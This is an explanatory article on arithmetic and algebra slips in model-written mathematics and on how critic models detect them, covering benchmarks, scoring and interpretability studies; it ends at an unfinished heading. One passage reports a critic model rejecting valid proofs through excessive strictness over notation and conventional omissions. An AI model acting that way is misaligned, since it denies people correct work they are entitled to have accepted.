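# Calculation errors in model-written mathematics and critics that recompute

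## What a calculation slip is and what it means to recompute

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce mathematics as text. Some lines of a typical solution report the result of a calculation, such as a product, an expanded bracket or the roots of an equation. Unless the model uses software for the calculation, it generates the result the same way it generates the surrounding words, and the result can be wrong. Teachers call such a mistake a slip, while the literature on language models mostly calls it a calculation error. To catch these errors, developers use critics, which are models that receive a problem and a proposed solution and report whether the solution is wrong and, if so, where. Critics grade benchmarks, supply feedback during training and help models correct their own work. Some critics only read the solution. Others work out parts of it again,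 which takes more effort but can catch errors that reading misses.

A school problem shows the difference. A rectangular plot measures x + 3 metres by 2x − 5 metres and has an area of 13 square metres. The task is to find the length of the longer side. Multiplying the sides gives 2x² + x − 15. Setting this equal to 13 gives 2x² + x − 28 = 0, so x = 3.5 (the other root, x = −4, would make both lengths negative). The sides are 6.5 m and 2 m, so the answer is 6.5 m.

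Now suppose a model writes this instead:

1. The area is the product of the sides, so (x + 3)(2x − 5) = 13.
2. Expanding, (x + 3)(2x − 5) = 2x² − x − 15.
3. Therefore 2x² − x − 28 = 0.
4. This factorises as (2x + 7)(x − 4) = 0, and lengths must be positive, so x = 4.
5. The longer side is x + 3 = 7 m.

Each numbered line is a step, a line or short passage that makes a claim one can judge right or wrong. The slip is in step 2, where the expansion gives −5x and 6x, which add up to x, but the model wrote −x. Step 3 subtracts 13, step 4 factorises, and step 5 adds 3 to 4, all correctly. Zhang and Graf (2025), in *Mathematical Computation and Reasoning Errors by Large Language Models*, coded model solutions line by line and called such lines "conditionally correct", because each is correct if the lines before it are accepted.

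The slip is hard to see for several reasons. Step 2 has the form expected from expanding two brackets, its first and last terms are right, and the wrong coefficient is wrong only in sign. Everything after it follows. The answer is a whole number, which looks more like the intended solution than 6.5 does. The correct and faulty equations have the same discriminant, 225, which is 15 squared, so both factorise cleanly, and the roots of one are the roots of the other with their signs reversed. Anyone who takes a tidy root as a sign of sound work will lean towards the wrong answer here. Much harder mathematics shows a similar pattern. In *IMProofBench*, a benchmark of research-level proof problems, Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues (2025) found that a model's flawed proof often contained just one false claim or one extra assumption, stated with confidence.

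### Calculation errors and setup errors

A calculation error is a mistake in working out a correct expression, whether in arithmetic or algebra. A setup error is a wrong expression for the problem, even if the working that follows is correct. Suppose the model had taken 13 to be the sum of the two sides. It would have written (x + 3) + (2x − 5) = 13, found 3x − 2 = 13, then x = 5, and answered 8 m. A critic could redo every calculation in that solution and find no error, because the only mistake is in the first equation, which misrepresents the problem.

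*Learning to Check* (2024), which trained small models to check solutions to grade-school word problems, makes the same distinction and adds another class, the goal error, where a step computes a quantity that does not help answer the question. For each step, its critic first checks whether the goal makes sense, then whether the expression fits the problem, and then whether the result is right. It stops at the first error, since there is little point in checking the arithmetic of a wrong expression.

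In practice, the line between calculation slips and other errors is less sharp. A solver might write 2x − 5 on one line and miscopy it as 2x + 5 on the next. Zhang and Graf group such copying mistakes with arithmetic and algebra mistakes as procedural errors. Human graders also disagree about what counts as a calculation error. When several mathematicians marked the same answers for Schmitt and colleagues, they agreed on whether the end result was correct in 93.7 percent of comparisons, but on whether the answer contained a calculation error in only 70.4 percent. Any count of slips in model-written mathematics is subject to this kind of disagreement.

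### Four checks of the same solution

A checker that re-reads the faulty five-step solution judges each step from its text without producing the result anew. This takes one pass over the text, but it only assesses whether the solution is plausible, and a slip like this one leaves it plausible: step 2 looks like an expansion, the later steps follow, and 7 m is a sensible length for the side of a plot. A careful reader may still notice the minus sign, and the measured rates at which critics catch errors vary widely. Telling a critic to be careful does not determine whether it recomputes or re-reads. One prompt in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) tells the model to go from beginning to end, verify every claim, stop at the first wrong one and watch especially for algebraic errors. A model can follow that instruction by expanding the brackets again, or by reading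 the line and judging it correct.

A second checker recomputes each step and compares its result with the written one. For step 2, it works out four small products (2x², −5x, 6x and −15) and adds them to get 2x² + x − 15. The middle term differs from the written one, so the checker now has both the location of the error and the correct line. It can also run the calculation backwards, similar to how *Learning to Check* tests results with inverse operations. Dividing 2x² − x − 15 by x + 3 should give exactly 2x − 5, but it gives 2x − 7 with a remainder of 6. The checker has to redo every calculation because it does not know beforehand which one is faulty, and this takes much more work for a proof of several pages than for five steps. Recomputing would also find no error in the 8 m solution.

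Substitution takes less computation. Substituting x = 4 into the problem gives sides of 7 m and 3 m, and so an area of 21 square metres instead of the required 13. One multiplication is enough to show that the answer is wrong, but not where the error occurred. The value has to be substituted into the original problem, because the equation in step 3 already contains the slip and x = 4 satisfies it (32 − 4 − 28 = 0). Zhang and Graf used substitution to grade one of their tasks, which had equations in two unknowns with infinitely many correct solutions, too many for an answer key to list. The method needs an answer that can be substituted, which proof problems usually don't have.

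The last checker re-solves the problem from the question alone, without looking at the five steps. It gets 6.5 m and compares that with 7 m. The disagreement shows that at least one of the two solutions is wrong, but not which, so someone has to look further or solve the problem again. Re-solving requires a whole new solution, which is the most work of any of these checks for a short solution like this one, and the new solution may contain errors. However, re-solving also checks the setup, since a new solution that multiplies the sides would contradict the 8 m answer as well as the 7 m one.

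### Scoring a critic

To compare critics, researchers need solutions whose errors they already know. Experts can mark the errors in real model output. For example, *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tests critics on 16 research-level proofs, three of them correct, in which referees found 24 errors. Researchers can also insert errors into correct solutions, so that they know each error's location and type. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) describes a set of 77 olympiad proofs made this way, six of them left without an error. Eight of the inserted errors are computational slips, which the paper describes as very minor mistakes that do not invalidate the overall argument.

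Recall is the share of real errors that a critic flags. A false alarm is a correct step or solution that the critic flags as wrong. Suppose 20 of 100 solutions contain a slip. A critic that flags 15 of those 20 has a recall of 75 percent, and if it also flags 8 of the 80 correct solutions, its false-alarm rate is 10 percent. Recall means little on its own, because a critic that flags all 100 solutions has perfect recall but also raises 80 false alarms, and its user must still check every solution by hand.

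Real critics err both by rejecting valid proofs and by accepting invalid ones. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave critics 888 model-written university-level proofs that experts had judged. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 95 valid proofs and accepted 112 invalid ones. The weaker open model Intern-S2-Preview-35B rejected only 17 valid proofs but accepted 251 invalid ones. Nearly all of GPT-5.5's false alarms came from excessive strictness, such as treating a conventional omission or a harmless choice of notation as a real error. To avoid rewarding critics that accept or reject everything, the benchmark scores each critic by the harmonic mean of its accuracy on valid proofs and its accuracy on invalid proofs, which is zero if either accuracy is zero.

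First-error location measures whether the critic names the earliest wrong step, which is step 2 in the plot solution. A critic that objects to step 5 because 7 times 3 is not 13 correctly judges the solution wrong but names the wrong step, and someone who repaired only step 5 would leave the original slip in place. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) counts this as a separate failure, less serious than missing the error altogether or faulting a correct proof.

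Kong and colleagues argue that long model-written proofs often contain minor slips before a more serious error, so labelling only the first error can miss the one that invalidates the proof. Their experts therefore read to the end and separate recoverable errors from the first fatal one. A critic's score depends on the location and reasons it gives for the error. When critics also had to explain the error as the experts did, the average share of invalid proofs counted as properly rejected fell by 12.3 percentage points.

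### How often models slip

In 2023 calculation was one of the main weaknesses of the best models. In *Have LLMs Advanced Enough?*, Arora, Singh and Mausam (2023) ran OpenAI's GPT-4 on mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from India's engineering entrance exam and checked its reasoning by hand on a random 100 of them. Of the 80 errors they found, 30 were computation errors, 15 were setup errors (which they call grounding errors), 34 came from missing or wrong concepts, and one came from a misread question. In *ARB*, Sawada, Paleka and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on university-level problems and found arithmetic mistakes in 48 percent of its answers to numerical mathematics questions, 16 percent of its proofs and 4 percent of its symbolic answers. Their error categories overlap, and the samples held only 20 to 40 problems in the larger subjects. They also suspect an undercount, since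 a grader who sees a hopeless approach may not check the arithmetic.

By 2025 this had begun to change. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, had judges record the first failure in model-written proofs for that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad. Flawed logic was the most common. The models were generally good at algebra and arithmetic even without software, although DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, made noticeably more such errors than the others. Zhang and Graf chose tasks that they expected models to get wrong. On products of two five-digit numbers, OpenAI's o1 got all 30 attempts right and the older GPT-4o got two. On a problem similar to the plot example, finding two numbers from their sum and product, GPT-4o got 25 of 30 and the other three models got all of them. Errors in the long products often came at the end, when the model added up the partial products.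 The slip in the plot example also came at this step, when adding −5x and 6x.

Calculation errors are rarely the main reason that proofs by the strong models of 2026 fail. Schmitt and colleagues asked the mathematicians who had written each research-level problem to mark the errors in answers from GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and other models. Logical errors were the most common, reaching 40 percent of answers for Claude Opus 4.6, while every other kind, including calculation errors, stayed well below 20 percent. The models could use Python and computer algebra systems, which must account for some of the low rate of calculation errors. Kong and colleagues sorted 94 failed GPT-5.5 proofs and attributed 41 to a wrong strategy or a misread problem. They attributed another 26 to reasoning errors, a class that includes computational mistakes, logical leaps and circular arguments, so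 calculation was the main fault in at most 28 percent of the proofs. The share looks smaller still in olympiad combinatorics, where *ComBench* (2026) attributes 41 percent of its imperfect proofs to a missing core idea and has no category for calculation errors.

*Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) lists 135 arithmetic and algebra errors, 61 of them plain numerical errors, alongside 230 logic errors and 185 errors in understanding the problem. It is hard to see a trend across counts like these because the problems, models and categories differ between studies.

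Most of these tables also record why a solution failed, so they can miss slips that didn't cause a failure. A wrong coefficient may go uncounted if the proof fails for a larger reason, and a proof can pass despite containing one. First Proof, a project in which mathematicians pose questions from their own unpublished research, released its third round in October 2026. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed seven of the ten problems, under a threshold that allows minor errors a reader could easily correct. Slips can also follow from a conceptual error. *EternalMath* (2026) describes "calculation drift" in research-level problems, where a model first misunderstands a concept and then loses consistency in its calculations as the argument grows longer.

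Even polished work by strong models contains mistakes. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OSVerify, an automated proof checker built on language models, found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven preprints that OpenAI had released after internal review. Experts confirmed the mistakes, and the main conclusions survived revision. The count includes errors of any kind, so it doesn't show how often calculation slips occur.

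## How often critics that only read catch calculation errors

A critic's score on calculation errors depends partly on where the wrong solutions come from. Real model output contains the errors a critic will encounter in use, but labeling it is slow. A wrong solution may also contain several errors, so a critic can reject it for a reason unrelated to the arithmetic.

Many researchers therefore plant errors. For a calculation error, they change the result of one step and carry the wrong value through the steps that depend on it. A planted slip may be one that no model would make, or it may be too easy to spot. Recall is also imprecise when there are few cases. The planted olympiad proofs contain only eight computational slips, so catching one more raises a critic's recall by 12.5 percentage points.

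### GPT-4 and nine kinds of planted error

Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning of Large Language Models*, planted errors on a larger scale. They had GPT-4 alter one step in each of a set of correct solutions, following a rule for the type of error they wanted. The problems came from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, and MathQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions at about the level of the GRE, an American graduate admissions test. The resulting dataset, EIC-Math, has 1,800 wrong solutions, 100 for each of nine error types from each collection. Evaluators checked 180 of the solutions and judged that 92.5 percent followed the rules.

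To create a calculation error, GPT-4 had to change only the result of a step and keep its numbers and operators. One example problem asks for a man's average travel time over three days of trips to a shop. The correct solution adds up the trips to 168 minutes and ends with 168 / 3 = 56. The version with a calculation error ends with 168 / 3 = 55. A counting error gives 168 / 2 = 84, and an operator error gives 168 + 3 = 171.

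The table shows the percentage of wrong solutions that GPT-4 (November 2023 version) flagged when the prompt asked only whether the solution was correct.

| Error type | Fault in the planted step | Flagged, GSM8K | Flagged, MathQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | Right expression, wrong result | 61 | 66 |
| Counting | Wrong count, such as two days for three | 99 | 87 |
| Context value | Wrong number copied from the question | 98 | 98 |
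| Contradictory step | Wrong number copied from an earlier step | 97 | 88 |
| Missing step | No sign of a step that the solution needs | 94 | 91 |
| Hallucination | Invented information | 92 | 98 |
| Unit conversion | Wrong conversion, such as 50 minutes to the hour | 98 | 98 |
| Operator | One wrong operator, such as plus for divide | 99 | 99 |
| Formula confusion | Wrong formula, such as perimeter for area | 99 | 100 |

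GPT-4 missed 39 of 100 calculation errors in GSM8K and 34 of 100 in MathQA, but at most 13 errors of any other type. With 100 cases, the sampling error is about ten points either way, so the difference between the two datasets means little, but the gap between calculation errors and the other types is much too large to be chance.

The shop example suggests why. An average of 171 minutes is impossible for three trips that take 168 minutes in total, and dividing by 2 contradicts the three days in the question. A critic can find either error by comparing the line with the text around it. Nothing in the text contradicts an average of 55 minutes, so the critic has to divide 168 by 3 to find that error.

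Models weaker than GPT-4 missed more calculation errors. GLM-4, a Chinese model that ranked second to GPT-4 overall, flagged 32 calculation errors in GSM8K and 34 in MathQA, although it flagged 85 and 77 percent of errors across all nine types. OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 flagged 44 and 33 calculation errors. Google's Gemini Pro flagged 6 in each collection, but it caught only about a fifth of errors across all types.

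Li and colleagues tested models on four tasks: deciding whether a solution contains an error, identifying the first wrong step, naming the type of error, and correcting the solution. Averaged over all four tasks and six models, accuracy was lowest for calculation errors, at 26.3 percent, and highest for hallucinations, at 45.6 percent.

These averages are much lower than recall, the share of errors for which a model said there was an error at all. A critic that notices an error but names the wrong type gets no credit on that task, and one of the six models, Meta's LLaMA-2-13B, averaged only 8 percent. Averaged over Li and colleagues' four tasks, the six models' recall was 43.0 percent for calculation errors and 60.5 percent for all errors. GPT-4's recall was 68.1 and 93.7 percent.

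GPT-4 missed many calculation errors but corrected nearly all of those it noticed. On the GSM8K correction task, it objected to 59 of the 100 solutions with a calculation error and reached the right answer 58 times. GLM-4 objected to 38 and reached the right answer 37 times. So both models could do the sums whose errors they had missed.

Missing steps show the opposite pattern. GPT-4's four-task average was almost the same for missing steps (60.8 percent) as for calculation errors (60.6 percent), but it detected an error in 93.5 percent of the solutions with a missing step. It lost points on the later tasks, mostly by misclassifying the error.

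The models often used "calculation error" as a default label. Across several prompts on GSM8K, GPT-4 labelled 336 planted operator errors as calculation errors and 179 as operator errors. A study that sorted errors by the critic's labels would therefore overstate how many calculation errors the critic found.

### Adding correct solutions

All 1,800 cases in EIC-Math are wrong solutions, so the rates above don't measure false alarms or show whether a critic can distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones. LLaMA-2-7B, the smaller of the two Meta models, flagged 58 calculation errors in GSM8K, nearly as many as GPT-4. But when the task was to find the first wrong step, it marked 91 percent of the GSM8K solutions as containing an error and correctly identified that step in only 18 percent, so the 58 flagged errors are weak evidence that it checks arithmetic.

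Li and colleagues also ran a smaller test that mixed 50 wrong solutions of each type with 50 correct ones. They tried three prompts. The first asked for a one-word verdict, the second also asked for an explanation, and the third told the model that the solution came from a student with a very poor level of mathematics and might contain many errors.

The paper scores the verdicts by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For each class, precision is the share of the solutions a critic puts there that belong there, and recall is the share of the solutions that belong there that the critic puts there. A critic that calls all 100 solutions correct when only half are has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1 on the correct solutions, so its F1 is 0.667. The LLaMA-2 models got exactly this score on GSM8K when they had to answer in one word, and the paper confirms that they called almost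 everything correct.

On calculation errors in GSM8K, GPT-4 scored 0.55 with the one-word prompt, which is worse than accepting every solution. It scored 0.76 when it had to explain its verdict and 0.67 with the prompt meant to make it suspicious. GLM-4 scored highest with the one-word prompt (0.70) and lower with the explanation prompt (0.63) and the suspicion prompt (0.58), so asking for an explanation doesn't reliably improve a critic. Both models scored lower on calculation errors than on the other eight error types under all three prompts. This low rank therefore doesn't depend on leaving out correct solutions.

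### How the planting changes the result

The score can depend on which model plants the errors. Li and colleagues had GLM-4 produce a smaller set, with 50 cases per collection for each of three error types. GPT-4 detected 82 percent of GLM-4's calculation errors, against 68 percent of those it had planted itself, while its rates for missing steps and unit conversions hardly changed. GLM-4 also detected more of the calculation errors in the GLM-4 set, by the same 14 points (61 percent against 47), so the gap probably arose because those errors were easier to spot, not because GPT-4 is worse at detecting its own.

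Critics score much higher when a solution contains a second error besides the calculation error. Li and colleagues prepared 50 solutions that combined a calculation error and a wrongly copied number in one step, and 50 with the two errors in separate steps. GPT-4 flagged all of the first group and 98 percent of the second. GLM-4 flagged 98 and 92 percent, although it had caught only 32 percent of calculation errors when they were the only error. Li and colleagues conclude that the copying error exposes the calculation error. A simpler explanation is that the models noticed only the copying error, which they caught in 94 to 98 percent of cases even when it was alone. Either way, a critic tested on naturally wrong solutions with several errors can score well without checking any calculations.

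The researchers planted calculation errors in solutions of two to nine steps, and at each position in eight-step solutions. Neither the length of the solution nor the position of the error had a significant effect on how often models caught it. Models did catch more errors when the solution was cut off at the wrong step. Li and colleagues suggest that the steps after an error may confuse the model. However, a truncated solution is also visibly unfinished, which gives the critic another reason to object.

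Naming the type of error in the prompt also raises scores. Gemini Pro's accuracy at correcting GSM8K solutions rose from 11.7 to 84.4 percent, and GPT-4's rose two points from 90.1 percent. Such a hint tells the model that the solution contains an error, and detecting errors is the part of the job that models do worst. Outside a test, nobody can give a critic this hint, because nobody knows yet whether there is an error.

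### A benchmark where arithmetic looks easy

*Exposing the Achilles' Heel* (Singh, Nambi and Vineet, 2025) seems to contradict EIC-Math. Its benchmark, MWP-MISTAKE, starts from 535 problems with correct solutions, ranging from fourth-grade arithmetic to the Indian entrance-exam questions that Arora and colleagues used. A program made six faulty versions of each solution by swapping numbers, replacing numbers with random ones, swapping operators, inserting an unrelated step, reordering the steps or deleting one. The benchmark also includes 1,216 wrong solutions that three small models wrote and volunteers checked.

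On GSM8K, OpenAI's GPT-4o did best on the changes that look like arithmetic errors. It scored 0.96 on replaced numbers, 0.93 on swapped operators and 0.92 on swapped numbers, but 0.84 on reordered steps and 0.67 on unrelated steps. Singh and colleagues conclude from such results that the model is good at finding arithmetic errors and wrong operations, and they recommend it to tutors for that purpose.

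MWP-MISTAKE used a program to insert errors into correct solutions. One solution contains the line "He has 8 months to earn this money because 12 - 4 = 8". Swapping the operator changes the equation to 12 * 4 = 8 and leaves the rest of the line unchanged. Replacing numbers turns "He needs to earn $50 a month because 400 / 8 = 50" into a line in which he needs $6 a month because 32 / 8 = 50. Both changes leave the old result next to an expression that no longer produces it, and the new expression does not fit the sentence or the lines around it. MWP-MISTAKE has no category for a correct expression with a wrong result, so its high scores do not conflict with the low scores in EIC-Math.

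One of the paper's illustrations contains a calculation error. The task is to find the product of the coordinates of the midpoint between (1, 1) and (−7, 5). The given solution has (1 + (−7)) / 2 = 6 for the first coordinate instead of −3, so it ends with 6 × 3 = 18. GPT-4o corrected the answer to −9, while GPT-3.5 Turbo called the reasoning correct and repeated 18.

GPT-4o found errors by small models more easily than errors by the program, with average scores of 0.94 and 0.80. Singh and colleagues attribute this to small models' errors spreading through several steps and forming a pattern, while the program's errors stay in one place. But in EIC-Math the wrong value also spreads, and critics still miss it. The small models' errors are often reasoning errors. In the problem about the man with 8 months to earn his money, two of them left out the 8 months and answered 40 jobs a month instead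 of 5. A critic can catch that omission without checking any arithmetic.

The small-model group also contains only wrong solutions, while the program's group includes the 535 correct ones, which GPT-4o often rejected. GPT-4o scored 0.69 on correct GSM8K solutions, and the older GPT-4 scored 0.95. GPT-4 was the more lenient critic, and it scored only 0.38 on reordered steps and 0.33 on unrelated ones.

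An F1 of 0.80 is hard to judge here because Singh and colleagues do not state whether the score treats wrong or correct solutions as the positive class. Six in seven solutions in the program's group are wrong, so if wrong solutions are the positive class, a critic that objected to every solution in that group would score 0.92, higher than any model in the study.

MWP-MISTAKE also shows that a critic can be worse at noticing its own errors than another model's, which matters when one model both writes and checks solutions. On problems from MATH, a collection of competition questions, GPT-4o scored 0.94 at noticing the small models' errors but 0.76 on a sample of 100 of its own wrong solutions. GPT-4 did about equally well on both.

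Critics may also score higher because they have seen the problems in training. Singh and colleagues gave models half of a published solution and asked for the rest, with and without naming the dataset it came from. On GSM8K, naming the dataset brought GPT-4o's text closer to the original (an overlap of 0.57 instead of 0.44), which suggests that it had seen the solutions in training. A critic that remembers the original solution can notice a changed number without doing the calculation. EIC-Math also uses GSM8K, so this could inflate its scores too.

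### Which wrong numbers critics notice

*Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) tested different kinds of wrong number. The test used 300 expressions with three whole numbers and two operations, such as 9 × (20 + 7). The limit on the size of the numbers ranged from 20 to 1,000. Five models received each expression with the output of a secretly broken calculator, which had one wrong digit (25 became 21), too many or too few digits (25 became 205), or the wrong sign (25 became −25).

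When the models had to answer the question with this calculator available, they often copied its output and made up a justification. GPT-3.5 got 23 percent right. Adding a sentence warning that the tool can be wrong raised its score to 53 percent, and raised GPT-4's score from 76 to 82 percent.

The researchers then asked the models only for a verdict on each output, and added 300 correct outputs to test for false alarms as well. Guessing would get 50 percent of the 600 verdicts right. Without a warning or written reasoning, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 1.5 got 92 percent right, GPT-3.5 got 79 percent, and Command-R, a smaller model from the company Cohere, got 62 percent. Warnings made the smaller models reject more incorrect outputs, but also many correct ones.

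An accuracy of 92 percent means 48 misjudged outputs. Even if all 48 were wrong outputs that GPT-4 accepted, it caught 84 percent of the wrong ones, which is 18 points above its better result in EIC-Math. The numbers here were often larger than those in school problems, so the arithmetic was no easier. GPT-4 probably did better because it saw one expression and one result and knew it had to check them, whereas in a written solution it has to decide which of several plausible lines to work out.

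The kind of wrong number caught most often varied by model. For GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 it was a wrong sign, for GPT-3.5 and Command-R an output of the wrong length, and for Command-R+, Cohere's larger model, a wrong last digit. Most of the models caught a wrong last digit more often than a wrong digit elsewhere. People also find the last digit easy to check, because it follows from the last digits of the inputs, so 120 × 131 has to end in zero.

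The numerical size of an error had surprisingly little effect on whether the models rejected it. Rejections followed the number of characters that differed from the correct answer much more closely. If the right answer is 123, an output of 119 is off by 4 and differs in two characters, while −123 is off by 246 and differs in one. Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that the models compare strings and don't reason about quantities. But GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 noticed wrong signs most often, even though a wrong sign changes only one character, so the number of differing characters cannot fully explain the rejections.

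Every model rejected far fewer wrong outputs when the correct answer was above a million. The models also did better on expressions they could solve without the calculator. But the stronger models rejected most wrong outputs even for expressions they had failed to solve, so a critic can sometimes tell that a number is wrong without being able to produce the right one.

Writing out their reasoning before the verdict helped some models and hurt others. GPT-4 rose from 92 to 96 percent and Gemini 1.5 from 92 to 95, but GPT-3.5 fell from 79 to 70 and Command-R+ from 83 to 73. Most errors with written reasoning were false alarms, caused by the model miscopying the expression as it worked. Recomputing in writing can therefore introduce new errors, at least for weaker models.

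### Reasoning models as critics

These figures by error type come from models released in 2023 and 2024, which mostly answered without long deliberation. Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought first, so they have more chances to redo a calculation. Singh and colleagues tested an early one, OpenAI's o1, against GPT-4o on four of their five collections. On the entrance-exam problems, the hardest of the four, o1 reached the right final answer in 86 percent of the cases with program-made errors, and GPT-4o in 38 percent. But o1 was no better at judging whether a solution was faulty. It scored 0.80 on the entrance-exam problems, against 0.79 for GPT-4o, and averaged about 7 points lower over the four collections.

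Part of this gap may come from the benchmark. Singh and colleagues say that reordering or deleting steps does not introduce an explicit error. A critic loses a point if it accepts such a solution after finding every statement true, and a model that checks more thoroughly could lose more points this way. Singh and colleagues give no scores by error type for o1, so their data cannot confirm this explanation or show how well o1 finds calculation errors.

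Newer tests use stronger critics on harder mathematics but rarely separate the types of error. In AdvancedMathBench, for example, Kong and colleagues count computational mistakes together with logical leaps and circular arguments, so when GPT-5.5 accepts an invalid proof, their figures don't show whether it missed a wrong sum or a gap in the argument. Calculation errors were clearly the hardest type for GPT-4 to catch in 2024. To find out whether that is still true of the reasoning models of 2026, researchers would need to repeat the EIC-Math comparison on them, with as many correct solutions as wrong ones and with longer problems than those in GSM8K.

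## Why a model can compute a sum and still miss a wrong one

GPT-4 and GLM-4 missed errors in sums that they could do themselves. Either a model does not work out the sum while it reads, or it does but the result does not affect its verdict. Researchers can investigate this in models whose weights are public, because they can record and change the models' internal computations. *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) did so with four small models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts: Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-1.5B, its mathematics version Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini.

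### Judging one-digit sums

Each prompt contained a short word problem, a worked solution and an unfinished sentence. In a typical prompt, Jane has 5 apples and gets 8 more. The solution gives 5 + 8 = 13, so Jane has 13 apples, and the prompt ends with "The above reasoning is". The model's next word, such as "valid" or "invalid", was its verdict.

Every problem involved adding two single-digit numbers with a total between 10 and 19. The researchers planted a wrong number from the same range, either in the sum (5 + 8 = 16, so Jane has 13 apples) or in the final answer (5 + 8 = 13, so Jane has 16 apples). They paired each faulty solution with its correct version and counted a pair as right only if the model judged both correctly. A model that always answers "valid" scores zero, and one that guesses scores about 25 percent. When the error was in the sum, Qwen-2.5-Math got 99 percent of the pairs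 right, Phi-3-Mini 90, Llama 88 and Qwen-2.5 61. The scores were almost the same when the error was in the final answer.

The researchers then looked for the circuit in each model that produces the verdict. A circuit is the small set of components and connections that produces a particular behaviour. These models pass text through a stack of 28 or 32 layers. Each position in the text has an activation, a long list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to. Within a layer, attention heads carry information from one position to another.

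Activation patching is one way to find a circuit. Researchers run the model on the faulty solution and store its activations. They then run it on the correct solution, but replace one component's activation with the stored one. If the verdict moves from "valid" towards "invalid", that component carries information about the error. Testing every connection this way would take too long, since even the smallest models here have 84,715 connections for each position in the text. Edge attribution patching estimates all the effects together by multiplying, for each connection, the difference between the two activations by the rate at which the verdict changes with that activation. This needs only two runs of the model and one backward pass, which calculates those rates.

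Bertolazzi and colleagues ranked the connections by estimated effect and added them until the circuit alone reproduced the model's preference between the two verdicts to within 1 percent. This took between 100 and 900 connections, less than 0.1 percent of the total. In Qwen-2.5, 49 of the 53 connections that detect a wrong final answer also help to detect a wrong sum. Most of the important connections are in the middle layers, at the position of the final answer, where the model has access to both written numbers.

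### Heads that match digits

Some attention heads in these circuits respond to whether the two written numbers match. When the sum and the final answer are both 13, one such head, in layer 12 of Qwen-2.5, strongly links the two 1s and the two 3s. When one number is 16 and the other 13, it still links the 1s but not the 6 and the 3. The 1s match in every prompt because all the totals lie between 10 and 19. Bertolazzi and colleagues call these consistency heads and found several in each model. Other heads respond strongly to digits that differ.

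A head of this kind responds to 16 and 16 as it does to 13 and 13. If the verdict depends on such heads, a model should miss an error that appears in both places, as in "5 + 8 = 16, so Jane has 16 apples". In a test of 1,000 such pairs for each of the eight templates, Qwen-2.5 got 12.4 percent right, Llama 12.3 percent and Phi-3-Mini 41 percent. Qwen-2.5-Math, which had been nearly perfect when only one number was wrong, got 3.4 percent. Yet all four models gave the correct sum every time they had to complete the equation themselves.

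The researchers also took the attention patterns of a few consistency heads (six in Qwen-2.5, two in Qwen-2.5-Math) from a run in which only the sum was wrong and inserted them into a run in which both numbers were wrong. Accuracy rose markedly in all four models. This is better evidence than the patterns alone because it shows that the heads affect the verdict. However, the researchers multiplied the inserted patterns by more than three, so the experiment doesn't show how much the heads contribute at their normal strength.

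Longer solutions repeat wrong numbers in the same way. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, discuss a model-written solution from the expert-annotated collection in *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025). One step needs 1024 mod 33, the remainder when 1024 is divided by 33. Since 31 × 33 = 1023, the remainder is 1, but the solution gives 29. It then gets three more remainders wrong and reuses the wrong values in later products. Multiplying by 29 changes a product that the correct remainder would have left unchanged.

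The final answer is wrong, but it agrees with the working, so Yu and colleagues record no contradiction. A critic would find no error by comparing the numbers in this solution with one another, but it could find the first error by doing one division. The same is true of the plot solution, where step 3 copies the wrong −x from step 2.

### A result that arrives too late

Bertolazzi and colleagues propose that the models do compute the correct sum, but too late for the comparison. They traced the circuits that calculate the sum and found most of the connections in the higher layers. They also trained a linear probe, a simple formula that predicts a quantity from a layer's activations, to read off the correct sum from prompts in which both written numbers were wrong. In Qwen-2.5 the probe succeeded only in the higher layers. Information only moves up through the layers, so a head in layer 12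 cannot compare the written number with a result that first appears in a higher layer.

The other models fit this account less well. Phi-3-Mini was the best at catching repeated errors, and a probe could already read the correct sum from its middle layers fairly well, as the account predicts. But the probe also had moderate success in the middle layers of Qwen-2.5-Math, which caught the fewest repeated errors.

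As a further test, the researchers gave the early layers the missing information. In Qwen-2.5, they added the layer 22 activation at the first digit of the written sum to the layer 1 activation at the second digit. Qwen-2.5 reads and writes numbers one digit at a time, so at the first digit its upper layers compute which digit should come next. The added activation presumably lets the model compare the correct second digit with the one in the text.

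The paper reports an improvement of "around 81%" on repeated errors, which almost certainly means percentage points, though it doesn't specify. A gain of 81 points would raise accuracy from 12.4 percent to about 93 percent, consistent with the paper's claim that the change effectively closes the gap between computing and checking. A relative gain of 81 percent would raise it only to about 22 percent. Accuracy did not drop much when only the sum was wrong. Qwen-2.5-Math and Phi-3-Mini also improved a lot after similar changes, but Llama improved only modestly.

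On this account, a critic could get the same benefit by writing out the sum. Once it has written 5 + 8 = 13, the 13 is part of the input to its lowest layers, and the consistency heads can compare this correct number with the 16. The models in this experiment could not do this because their verdict was the next word they produced. That may be why GPT-4 judged calculation errors better when it had to explain its verdict, although GLM-4 got worse.

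The experiment covers only additions of two single digits in small models, and Bertolazzi and colleagues leave larger models and other operations to future work. Edge attribution patching is an approximation, so the circuits it finds may be incomplete. GPT-4 missed a wrong result that the later steps repeated, which is the kind of error consistency heads would miss, but this does not show that GPT-4 has such heads or relies on them.

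### Correct answers inside a model that writes wrong ones

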